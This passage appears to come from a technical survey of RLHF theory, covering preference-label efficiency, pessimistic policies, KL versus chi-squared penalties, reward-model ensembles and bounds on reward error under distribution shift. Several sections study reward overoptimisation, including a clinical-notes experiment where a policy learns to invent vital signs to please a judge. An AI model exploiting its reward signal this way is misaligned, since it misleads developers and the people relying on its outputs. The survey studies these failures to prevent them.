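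Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are cheap. Whether a large N helps when labels are scarce depends on how people choose the best answer. The paper gives log₂ N as the number of comparisons in a knockout tournament, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best of N answers takes N − 1 comparisons. The 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would therefore take 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 for the pairs with N = 2. A large N saves labelling effort only if people can pick out the best answer almost at a glance, as they might with images.

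Under the formula for the gaps, two answers end up further apart if the model often produces answers of intermediate quality, so another option is to change which answers the model produces. In a test with 512 pairs and N = 4, sampling more low-scoring answers improved accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, and sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it. This fits the idea that mediocre answers help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on UltraFeedback, sampling fewer middle-scoring answers helped. Those results fit the theory only with further assumptions about which comparisons matter in the test.

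### Answers that share a beginning

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed changing how the answers themselves are related. It compares "chain-based" data, in which the language model writes every answer independently, with "tree-based" data, in which answers branch off from shared beginnings. "Chain-based" here does not refer to comparing neighbours in a line.

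One way to measure the quality of a dataset is to represent the possible answers to one prompt as points in a network. Some links come from labelled comparisons and others from similarities that the language model already captures, such as similar meanings. Each link leaves some uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two answers it joins. The distance between any two answers is the variance that remains along the best path between them, and the dataset's quality is measured by the average distance over all pairs. Connectivity is a similar measure, but it uses the worst case instead of the average.

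For n comparisons, Qiu and colleagues claim that trees can reduce this variance by a factor of up to log n / log log n. Trees have the advantage only when the answers are very diverse and the similarity links leave substantial uncertainty. If those links leave very little uncertainty, chains do better, and in the other cases the two have the same growth rate. Qiu and colleagues compare upper limits on the variance, so their result doesn't prove that trees have less variance on any particular dataset.

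The factor is also modest for realistic amounts of data. In the case that favours trees, it is (log n)^(1 − α) / log log n, where α lies between 0 and 1 and describes how quickly similarity links tighten as the answers are divided into smaller groups. With n = 20,000 comparisons and constants ignored, the factor is 1.4 at α = 0.5 and 0.9 at α = 0.7, which would still slightly favour chains.

The theory assumes that labels record how much better one answer is than another, with a particular kind of random noise, and treats yes-or-no labels as an approximation. It also assumes that a trained reward model combines the evidence in the network of comparisons about as well as possible. Qiu and colleagues support this second assumption by analogy, since each comparison adjusts the scores until training converges, but they don't prove it for neural networks.

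The experiments covered dialogue, summarisation and school mathematics, with about 20,000 comparisons of each type per task. After PPO training, policies trained with the tree-based reward model won 74% of comparisons against the chain-based ones in dialogue, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summarisation, an average of 65%. GPT-4 labelled the training data and judged the results. For the tree-based pairs, it also received the shared beginning as context, to focus it on where the answers differed. Some of the improvement could therefore come from clearer labels, and the experiments didn't measure the variance that, in theory, trees reduce.

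## A reward estimate that converges and a policy that still fails

The bounds on pairwise accuracy do not show how well a policy performs once it can choose answers that people rarely compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied this question for linear reward models in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and much of the later theory starts from their answer. They prove that the learned reward converges to the true reward on pairs like the labelled ones. They also construct a case where the policy that maximises the learned reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons are collected, and they show how a more cautious policy avoids this.

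### What the comparisons determine

The reward is again w·φ, now with D features and true weights w*. Ordinary training without a margin term learns weights ŵ from n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*)) ≤ C × √((D + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)).

C is a constant, and Σ is the data covariance matrix, the average of ddᵀ over the labelled pairs (written Σ_P in the connectivity formula). The full statement adds a small term to Σ so that it can be inverted. γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps, so a wide range of rewards makes γ smaller and weakens this bound too.

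The left side is a weighted norm that equals the root-mean-square error of the model's reward gaps on the labelled pairs, since the error on one gap is (ŵ − w*)·d. An error in a weight contributes to this norm only to the extent that the compared answers differ in that feature.

Suppose the first feature is 1 for a long answer and the second is 1 for an answer that cites a source. In 99% of the comparisons, both answers are long and only one cites a source. In the other 1%, one answer is long, one is short and neither cites a source. If the two weights are off by e₁ and e₂, the squared norm is 0.01e₁² + 0.99e₂². A norm of 0.1 limits the error in the weight on sources to about 0.1, but the weight on length could be off by 1. Without those 1% of comparisons, the weight on length could take any value without changing the norm. Connectivity summarizes this weakness in a single worst-case number.

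With 4,096 features, no gap above 2 and C = 1, the bound guarantees that the error in the gaps is at most 0.5 only after about 1.5 million comparisons.

### One label that decides the policy

The counterexample has one prompt and four answers. Zhu and colleagues give only numbers, but the same two features, length and sources, fit them. The true weights are −1 for length and 0.1 for a source. (A third feature is zero for every answer and only lets the weights sum to zero, which the theory requires.)

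| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with a source | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| Long, no source | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| Short, no source | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Short, with a source | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

The first n − 1 comparisons are between the two long answers. The last is between the long and short answers without a source, so the best answer never appears in a comparison.

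The two answers in each of the n − 1 comparisons differ only in the source, so these comparisons determine the source's weight well but give no information about length. The length weight depends entirely on the one remaining label. In that comparison the true reward gap is 1 in favour of the short answer, so the labeller picks the long one with probability σ(−1), or about 27%.

When that happens, raising the weight on length always lowers the loss. Training therefore raises it until w reaches the theory's size limit, which for large n gives a weight of about 1.36 instead of −1. Each long answer then scores about 1.36 higher than the short answer that matches it on sources, so the greedy policy picks a long answer. That answer's true reward is at most −0.9, and the best answer's is 0.1, so the regret is at least 1. A 27% chance of a regret of 1 gives an expected regret of about 0.27.

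The published proof gives a lower bound of only 0.1 on expected regret because it also requires the other comparisons to have typical outcomes, which it shows happens with probability one half for n above 500. This requirement is mostly unnecessary, since a positive weight on length is enough to make the greedy policy choose a long answer. A direct calculation shows that the expected regret is above 0.26 for every n greater than 1.

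Meanwhile, the reward model looks very accurate. With 10,000 comparisons, the weight on length is off by 2.36, but this error affects only one pair and adds 0.024 to the root-mean-square error. The model will almost certainly put the other 9,999 pairs in their true order.

The regret persists however many comparisons are collected only because the number of comparisons between long and short answers stays at one while n grows. If they made up 1% of the data, 100,000 comparisons would include 1,000 of them, and the model would almost never get the sign wrong. The example therefore shows that n alone can't guarantee low regret, not that greedy policies fail forever on a fixed source of data. A large dataset may still have only one label on the question that matters. That seems realistic for language models, which can write many kinds of answers that appear once or twice in any dataset.

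### Choosing by the lower estimate

The cautious alternative is *pessimism*. It starts from a confidence set, which contains every weight vector within a distance f of ŵ in the weighted norm. With f equal to the right side of the bound, the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower estimate of a policy's reward is its average reward under the least favourable weights in the set, and the pessimistic policy is the one with the highest lower estimate. For a linear model,

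lower estimate = ŵ·u − f × √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u),

where u is the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus a fixed reference vector v. The reference is there because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The square root is the coverage factor. It's large when the policy's answers differ from the reference in ways that the labelled pairs rarely do.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's regret is at most 2f times the coverage factor of the best policy. The proof splits the regret into three parts:

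1. The best policy's true reward minus its lower estimate.
2. The best policy's lower estimate minus the chosen policy's lower estimate.
3. The chosen policy's lower estimate minus its true reward.

The second part can't be positive, because the chosen policy has the highest lower estimate. The third can't be positive either if the confidence set contains the true weights. That leaves only the first part, so the data need to cover the best policy but not every policy the optimiser might choose. For a greedy policy, the third part can be positive, because the policy's own reward may be overestimated.

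The table applies this to the counterexample when the single label favours the long answer. It uses n = 10,000, an illustrative f = 4/√n = 0.04, and the short answer without a source as the reference.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Coverage factor | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with a source | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 | −2.54 |
| Long, no source | −1.0 | 1.36 | 100 | −2.64 |
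| Short, no source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, with a source | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.06 |

The pessimistic policy picks the best answer. With more data of the same kind, the amount subtracted from the long answers would stay at 4, because f shrinks like 1/√n while their coverage factor grows like √n. For the best answer, the coverage factor is √(n/(n − 1)), which the paper prints without the square root, so the amount subtracted shrinks to zero as n grows. With only 400 comparisons, f would be 0.2 and the policy would pick the short answer without a source, at a regret of 0.1.

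This success depends heavily on linearity. The best answer was never in a comparison, and its coverage factor is close to 1 only under the assumption that a source adds as much to a short answer as to a long one. If that assumption were false, the lower estimate could be too high.

How well pessimism works also depends on the reference, because it guards against doing worse than the reference and gives little protection when the reference is bad. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb, and here that belongs to the long answer without a source. With this reference, the lower estimate for the long answer with a source is 0.06, and both short answers fall below −2 whichever way the single label goes. The pessimistic policy then always picks a long answer and has a regret of 1, which is worse than the greedy policy's average regret. The theorem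 still holds, but the best answer's coverage factor is now 100 and the bound is 8, which is too large to guarantee anything.

No method can do much better across all linear problems in which the best policy's coverage factor is at most Λ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for Λ of at least 2, more than six features and enough data, every method has a regret of at least a constant times Λ√(D/n) on some problem in this class. Their construction gives each prompt a rarely compared answer that is either slightly better or slightly worse than a common one, with too few labels to tell which. Pessimism matches this rate up to a constant, but that constant contains 1/γ, so it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

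### How far a KL penalty does the same job

The pessimistic algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, has a similar effect because it keeps the policy among answers that the labelled data cover. If they are right, most developers already use a form of pessimism, since Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a KL penalty.

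The analogy is loose because the KL penalty depends on how often the reference policy gives an answer, not on how well the labels determine that answer's reward. Suppose the reference policy in the counterexample gives each answer as often as it appears in the 10,000 comparisons, so it almost always writes a long answer. If the single label is misleading, the trained policy also almost always writes a long answer, at every β. Even if the label is right, the best policy under the penalty at β = 0.5 gives a short answer less than one time in a thousand.

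The KL penalty can also be too weak. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that, with rewards between 0 and R, it allows the policy to make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as before. They propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, equal to β times the average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over the policy's answers. Combined with a KL term, it limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 2 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 21 instead of 485 million.

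In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.5 chooses the overrated answer C 97.5% of the time. Under the chi-squared penalty alone with the same β, the best policy chooses C 0.65% of the time, and its true reward is 0.73, compared with −2.9 under KL.

Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO by adding the probability ratio itself to the log ratio in the loss. They prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy the data cover well, which ordinary DPO can't guarantee. However, the bound includes a factor of exp(2R), and the ideal value of β depends on unknown quantities. They also assume the network can represent the ideal policy. Other methods add an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO for the same protection, but Huang and colleagues show that this can fail unless the set of possible policies is convex, an unrealistic assumption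 for language models.

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that a policy trained on the plain reward estimate, with a KL penalty and no pessimism, needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to reduce its regret to ε. Without a KL penalty, the usual rate is 1/ε². Regret here is how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy when both are scored by true reward minus the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy can't make any answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, which limits the harm from a reward error on an answer the reference policy rarely gives.

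The two results concern different questions. A policy can score perfectly on Wu and colleagues' measure and still lose a lot of true reward by staying near the reference policy. Their bound for online training also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Reward models that aren't linear

Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to some nonlinear rewards, but one term in it doesn't shrink with more data. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by working with reward functions instead of weights. Their confidence set contains every reward function in a chosen class that explains the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. They then choose the policy whose expected reward exceeds that of a reference distribution by the most, under the function in the set least favourable to that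 policy.

The coverage factor is now the largest value, over all functions in the class, of the error in the policy's average lead over the reference divided by the root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs. Regret against any policy is at most proportional to that policy's coverage factor divided by √n. This bound requires the class to contain the true reward, and it depends on the slope of the sigmoid as before. If the reference is the distribution of the labelled answers, a policy that matches it has a coverage factor of zero, so with high probability the trained policy does at least as well as those answers. In linear problems, the bound matches the earlier one up to logarithmic factors.

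The method isn't practical as it stands because, according to Zhan and colleagues, the last step, finding the policy with the best worst case, is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty for fitting the labels poorly.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training method called PET. PET starts from an ordinary reward model, samples 64 answers to a prompt and finds the one the model scores highest. It then adjusts the model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer, while the usual preference loss keeps the model consistent with the labels. As a result, answers keep high scores only where the comparisons support them.

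The experiment used models with 1 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model compared their summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the policies' win rates after PPO training.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a nearly useless policy, while the pessimistic one held up well at 40.8%. That is barely higher than the standard recipe's 40.2%, and the results have no error ranges. In the same comparison, Huang and colleagues' method reached 39.2% and plain DPO 38.8%. The experiment is stronger evidence that pessimism can replace the KL penalty than that it produces better summaries.

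Xu and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover the 40.8% result, because it applies to best-of-N selection with a reward model that solves the training problem exactly, and the table's policies were trained with PPO. The theorem guarantees performance close to that of any best-of-N policy that the data cover, but the bound on the gap includes a factor of (1 + exp(R))² for rewards between −R and R, which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The practical drawback is the sampling, since every update of the reward model needs fresh answers scored against its current version.

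Other methods follow the linear theory more closely. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a lower confidence bound on each answer's reward and uses it in best-of-N selection. The bound's confidence level is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds a regulariser based on a neural reward model's internal representation, but its proof that the regulariser matches pessimism covers only a linear reward on fixed features.

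### Ensembles as a substitute for the confidence set

An approximation that needs less compute is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of sparse training data. Developers can give each answer the lowest score in the ensemble, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats these rules as particular ways of handling a reward model that returns a distribution instead of a single number. It derives a single effective reward from that distribution, and developers can use this reward in the usual objective with a KL penalty.

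Preference comparisons don't determine the zero point of a model's scores, so developers have to align the scores of different models before taking the lowest. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for DPO by training each model in an ensemble on part of the data and subtracting that model's average implicit reward on the remaining answers to the same prompt. It then takes the lowest adjusted reward. Developers don't need to know how the labelled answers were distributed, but they have to train several models.

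An ensemble can be much less cautious than the confidence set it stands in for. The confidence set contains every reward function that the labels can't rule out, including the true one with high probability, while an ensemble contains only the few that training found. In the counterexample, linear models trained to convergence on the same data all reach the same weights, whatever their starting points. They all score a long answer highest, so it still ranks first when each answer is given its lowest score from the ensemble.

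Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such shared errors matter when developers average the scores. If each of J models has an error variance of σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6σ², and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5σ². For best-of-N selection with roughly normal errors, the expected regret against the best of the N sampled answers is at most 2√(2v log N), where v is the variance of the averaged error. Going from one model to five therefore lowers this bound by only 23%, while training and scoring take five times as much compute.

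Disagreement can't reveal the shared part of the error either. If every model overrates an answer by 2, the scores are the same as if the answer really were better by 2, and even the lowest score is 2 too high. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it, and worked better when their members already differed before reward training. They recommend measuring the shared error with two independent outside checks on quality, such as an exact verifier and a judge kept out of the ensemble.

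## How reward error grows as the policy moves away from the data

Training can make a rarely compared answer thousands of times more common, and any error in its score then counts thousands of times more. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the resulting difference between the score developers measure for a policy and the score it would get under the true reward.

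### Three sources of error

Developers measure the score on n prompts, with K sampled answers to each. Every answer contributes its learned reward minus β times its log ratio, log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). Averaged over all the policy's answers, the log ratio equals the KL divergence. Single answers can have extreme values, though, so many training programs clip the log ratio to between −τ and τ. The true score has no clipping and averages over all possible prompts and answers. Tang and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

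1. Sampling error, because developers test only some prompts and answers.
2. Reward-shift error, which is the average difference between learned and true reward on the policy's own answers.
3. Clipping error, which is the difference between the clipped penalty and the exact one.

More testing reduces the sampling error but not the other two parts of the error. With rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 prompts, four answers to each prompt, β = 0.1 and τ = 10, the sampling error is at most 0.21 with 95% probability for a policy fixed in advance. If developers use the same prompts to choose among 20 saved versions of the policy, this bound rises to 0.29. With 100,000 prompts, the bound for a policy fixed in advance would fall from 0.21 to 0.02.

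### The reward-shift bound

Let D be the distribution of prompts and answers in the labelled data, P the policy distribution, and e(x, y) the learned reward minus the true reward. The ratio w = P/D measures how much more common an answer is under the policy than in the data. An average over P equals an average over D with each answer weighted by w, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|average of e over P| = |average of w × e over D| ≤ √(average of w² over D) × √(average of e² over D).

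The last factor is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the labelled distribution. The factor before it is the coverage coefficient,

C = √(1 + χ²(P, D)),

where the chi-squared divergence χ²(P, D) is the average of (w − 1)² over D. If the policy distribution matches the data, C is 1. Otherwise it is larger, and the policy's reward error is at most C times the training error.

No probability enters this step. The inequality holds for every policy, including one that training has steered towards the reward model's mistakes. It does need some assumptions:

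- The policy produces nothing that the data could not contain. If it gives any probability to an answer that has none under D, C is infinite.
- C is finite, which can fail even when the first condition holds.
- The training error is the true average over D. Nobody can observe it, and Tang and colleagues don't derive it from the number of comparisons.

A language model gives almost any text some probability, so the first condition usually holds in theory if the labelled answers were plain samples from the reference policy. Many developers instead use sampling settings that rule out unlikely words, or label answers from other models. C then has to be measured against those answers, and it can be large or even infinite at the first step of training, when the KL divergence from the reference policy is still zero.

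The bound also treats the learned reward as an absolute score, but comparisons determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues, who proposed the chi-squared penalty, prove a version that limits the average error in the reward gap between an answer from the policy and one from the reference policy. This version contains the same kind of factor.

New prompts add to the shift. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most a factor for prompts times a factor for answers. If code makes up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, the factor for prompts is about 1.7. The factor for answers comes from the worst prompt, so the policy's answers to one unusual prompt can determine it.

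### One answer in 10,000

Suppose every true reward is 0, and the reference policy gives a particular answer once in 10,000 samples. The reward model scores that answer 1 and every other answer 0. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is √(1/10,000) = 0.01, which looks very low.

With β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty makes the overrated answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others. The policy then gives that answer 69% of the time, at a KL divergence of 5.7. The average learned reward is 0.69 and the average true reward is 0, so the reward error is 0.69. C is 69, so the bound is 69 × 0.01 = 0.69, which matches the error to the precision shown. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is tight when the weights are largest exactly where the errors are, and training a policy against the reward model puts the largest weights there.

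This policy hasn't lost any true reward because there was none to lose. If the overrated answer had a true reward of −1, the policy would be the same, but its true reward would be −0.69, and the training error would still be only 0.02.

The labels provide little evidence that the answer is overrated. 10,000 random comparisons contain 20,000 answers, so the overrated one should appear about twice, and there is a 14% chance that it never appears. If it appears in two comparisons with equally good answers, there is a 25% chance that both labels favour it. Training with the logistic loss then keeps raising its score, and adding a margin term would raise it faster.

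Wide, accurate margins between the other answers don't make the one score that decides what the policy writes any more accurate. The other answers could all have different true rewards, and the reward model could separate every pair of them by a comfortable margin. Those pairs make up 99.98% of the data, so the average loss would be low and the guarantees for new pairs from the same source would look strong, even if that one score were wrong.

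Clipping can make the outcome worse. The overrated answer's log ratio is 8.8, so the exact penalty is 0.88 each time the policy gives it. Clipping at τ = 5 reduces this to 0.5, well below the learned reward of 1. A policy that exactly maximised the clipped objective would give the overrated answer at least 99.3% of the time. Tang and colleagues recommend setting τ so that the share of answers clipped matches the sampling error, which for 1,000 prompts with four answers each means clipping the most extreme 14%. In this example, their rule would set τ at 8.8 and clip nothing.

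### Why the KL divergence is a weak guard

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ over the policy's answers. If the labelled answers come from the reference policy and the prompts are the same, C² is the average of the ratio itself. A logarithm grows slowly, so an answer can become far more common while the KL divergence rises only a little. The table shows a policy that gives 10% of its output to one rare answer and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

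| How often the reference policy gives the answer | KL divergence | C |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Once in a million | 1.06 | 100 |
| Once in 100 million | 1.52 | 1,000 |

From the first row to the last, the KL divergence grows by a factor of 2.5, while the possible reward error grows by a factor of 100. The KL divergence therefore gives only a lower limit on C, exp(KL/2), so C can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is small.

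Best-of-N selection spreads the same divergence much more evenly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives its KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N and its chi-squared divergence as (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), so

C² = N²/(2N − 1).

At N = 1,000, best-of-N has a KL divergence of 5.9, slightly more than in the example, but its C is only 22, and the lowest possible at that divergence is 19. C stays low because best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before. It would return the overrated answer 9.5% of the time, whereas the policy trained with the KL penalty returns it 69% of the time. A developer who compared the two methods by KL divergence alone would judge best-of-N slightly riskier.

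These formulas assume that no two answers have the same score, so the comparison requires tiny differences in score between the correctly scored answers. With ties, the KL formula gives only an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) provides a closer estimate. If every answer except the overrated one scored exactly 0, the KL divergence of best-of-1,000 would be only 0.56, and it would still return the overrated answer 9.5% of the time.

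### Penalising the ratio itself

In this notation, Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty is β × C². A short calculation shows why it works. Write s for the root-mean-square training error. By the reward-shift bound, a policy's true reward is at least its learned reward minus C × s. A square is never negative, so

C × s ≤ β × C² + s²/(4β).

The learned reward minus the chi-squared penalty therefore exceeds the true reward by at most s²/(4β), whatever the policy does. Apart from that constant, the penalised reward is a lower estimate of the true one, which makes this a form of pessimism. Since the trained policy has the highest penalised reward, its shortfall against any other policy is at most

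C* × s + β × C*² + s²/(4β),

where C* belongs to the other policy. The trained policy's own C has dropped out. With β = s/(2C*), the total is 2C*s. If the training error is 0.01 and some good policy has C* = 2, the trained policy falls short of it by at most 0.04.

This kind of calculation doesn't work for the KL penalty, because β × KL grows more slowly than C × s on rare answers. In the example, the chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 would limit the overrated answer to 0.06% of the output.

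Developers could also limit the damage by raising β in the KL penalty, but then the policy learns less from the scores that are right. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives one excellent answer, worth 1, with probability 1 in 20,000, and one bad answer, worth 0, with the same probability. Its remaining answers are worth 0. With 10,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears. The labels then provide no way to distinguish the two, so the reward model may swap their scores. The table shows how much less true reward the best policy under each penalty earns than a policy that always gives the decent answer.

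| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.344 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.094 |

At β = 0.05, the KL penalty lets the bad answer rise to 69% of the output. Every answer that appeared in the data becomes less likely, including the decent one. At β = 0.1 the KL penalty loses only 0.011, so the table doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that no choice of β gives it a good trade-off here. They rely on a more elaborate construction in an appendix for the stronger claim. The small problem does show that the KL penalty is fragile, since halving β from 0.1 multiplies the loss by more than 30. Developers can't see the loss growing, because the learned reward rises. The chi-squared penalty is safe at low values of β but too restrictive at 0.2, where it loses more than the KL penalty does.

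Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the chi-squared divergence from another direction. They assume that the learned reward has a correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's answers. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

The proof again uses Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to the part of the learned reward that is uncorrelated with the true one. For best-of-N with r = 0.9 and normally distributed learned rewards, the guaranteed gain first rises and then disappears:

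| N | Gain in learned reward | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | None |

A correlation of 0.9 is high for a reward model, but the guarantee no longer holds by N = 64. The true gain does not necessarily fall at that point. If the two rewards were jointly normal, for example, it would stay at 0.9 times the gain in learned reward. But the theorem covers every distribution with that correlation, including those where the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

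Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties by training language models against a small reward model and treating a larger one as the true reward. With the best penalty strength for each, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs (0.27), so the experiment is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared over KL. The researchers chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which developers don't have.

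The difference was much larger in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of insulin dosing, but it came from which shift was penalised rather than from the choice of divergence. A KL penalty on each separate dose did no better than the starting policy, because small changes in many doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising the shift in the whole pattern of glucose levels and doses cut the losses by about a third, and KL and chi-squared gave similar results. The two ways of measuring the shift are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

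Developers can apply the same idea without training a policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the chi-squared penalty to select among sampled answers, accepting each at random with a probability that depends on its score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to using squared error for such methods, because squared error depends on the scale of the scores and best-of-N doesn't. It also calls the chi-squared penalty ad hoc and replaces it with a broader measure of how much of the policy's probability exceeds M times the reference policy's. With that measure and a well-tuned penalty, the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

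### When the ratio exaggerates the danger

C reflects every change in the policy's answers, including changes unrelated to the reward model's mistakes. If the reference policy opens one answer in 10,000 with a certain greeting and the trained policy always uses it, C is 100. The greeting may not affect the reward model's score, in which case the reward error is zero.

The bound gets weaker as answers get longer. Suppose the average ratio is 1.05 for each word and the words are independent. For a 200-word answer, C² is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so C is about 130. The KL divergence, which adds up over words instead of multiplying, is below 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative unless the training error is under 0.008. Ordinary training could easily change a policy this much without harm.

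The bound is loose because it treats each answer as unrelated to all others. A reward model that has learned to recognise factual errors can also recognise them in answers that nobody has compared. The linear theory of Zhu and colleagues avoids the problem by measuring the coverage of features instead of whole answers. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) does the same and proves that, under a condition on feature coverage, the trained policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of features. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in those features, and the paper warns that relying on its bounds where this assumption fails could lead developers to underestimate errors.

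Neither measure describes language models well. The density ratio allows for an isolated mistake like the one in the example, but it doesn't account for what the network generalises correctly. The linear theory does account for generalisation, but it assumes that an answer's score can be wrong only if the weight on some feature is wrong, which rules out isolated mistakes.

### Labelling what the optimised policy would write

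A penalty keeps the policy away from answers whose scores are uncertain. Developers can instead collect preference labels on those answers. Tang and colleagues point out that labeling answers closer to the policy's own reduces C, while collecting more labels in general reduces the training error, but they don't work out how to divide a labeling budget between the two.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) studies which answers to label when experts can check only a few. Developers start with a cheap judge, such as a language model with a scoring rubric. They correct it using expert ratings of n answers, then train the policy against the corrected judge. They usually draw those answers from the reference policy. In the one-in-10,000 example, it takes 10,000 ratings on average to find the overrated answer once this way. The policy trained against the uncorrected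 scores gives that answer 69% of the time, so two or three samples from that policy would probably be enough to find it.

Their theorem makes this precise for regret under the KL-penalised objective:

regret ≤ (1/(2β)) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error on the answers chosen for labelling.

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a policy that training might produce to its probability of being chosen for labelling. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every policy that would result from a reward fairly close to the judge's. They take each answer's highest probability under any of these policies, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. They call the resulting distribution the envelope and prove that it has the smallest worst-case coverage factor. Developers can sample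 from it by training a policy against the uncorrected judge, drawing answers from that policy and keeping the less likely ones more often.

That extra weight on less likely answers matters when the judge overrates several answers by different amounts. Without it, nearly all the samples would be of the most overrated answer. Once the experts had corrected that answer's rating, the next policy would mostly produce the second most overrated one.

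For example, suppose that 100 equally rare bad answers together make up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs. The judge scores each of them 1, their true reward is −1, and β = 0.1. After 700,000 ratings of answers from the reference policy, the trained policy would, with 95% probability, still give bad answers at least a fifth of the time. About 1,500 ratings of answers from the envelope are enough to find all 100 with 95% probability. The theorem assumes that each rating corrects only the rated answer. A judge that learned from one bad answer to recognise the others would need far fewer ratings under either method.

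Dandapanthula and colleagues tried the method on clinical notes that a small language model writes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. They drew eight notes from either the reference policy or the envelope and had GPT-5.6 models rate them and rewrite the judge's rubric. After 128 steps of DPO, the results were:

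| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling reference-policy notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope notes prevented the damage, and the two trained policies differ in quality by well over the margin of error. Compared with no training, though, quality improved by only 0.007. The "true" reward here comes from another language model, because no physician rated any notes.

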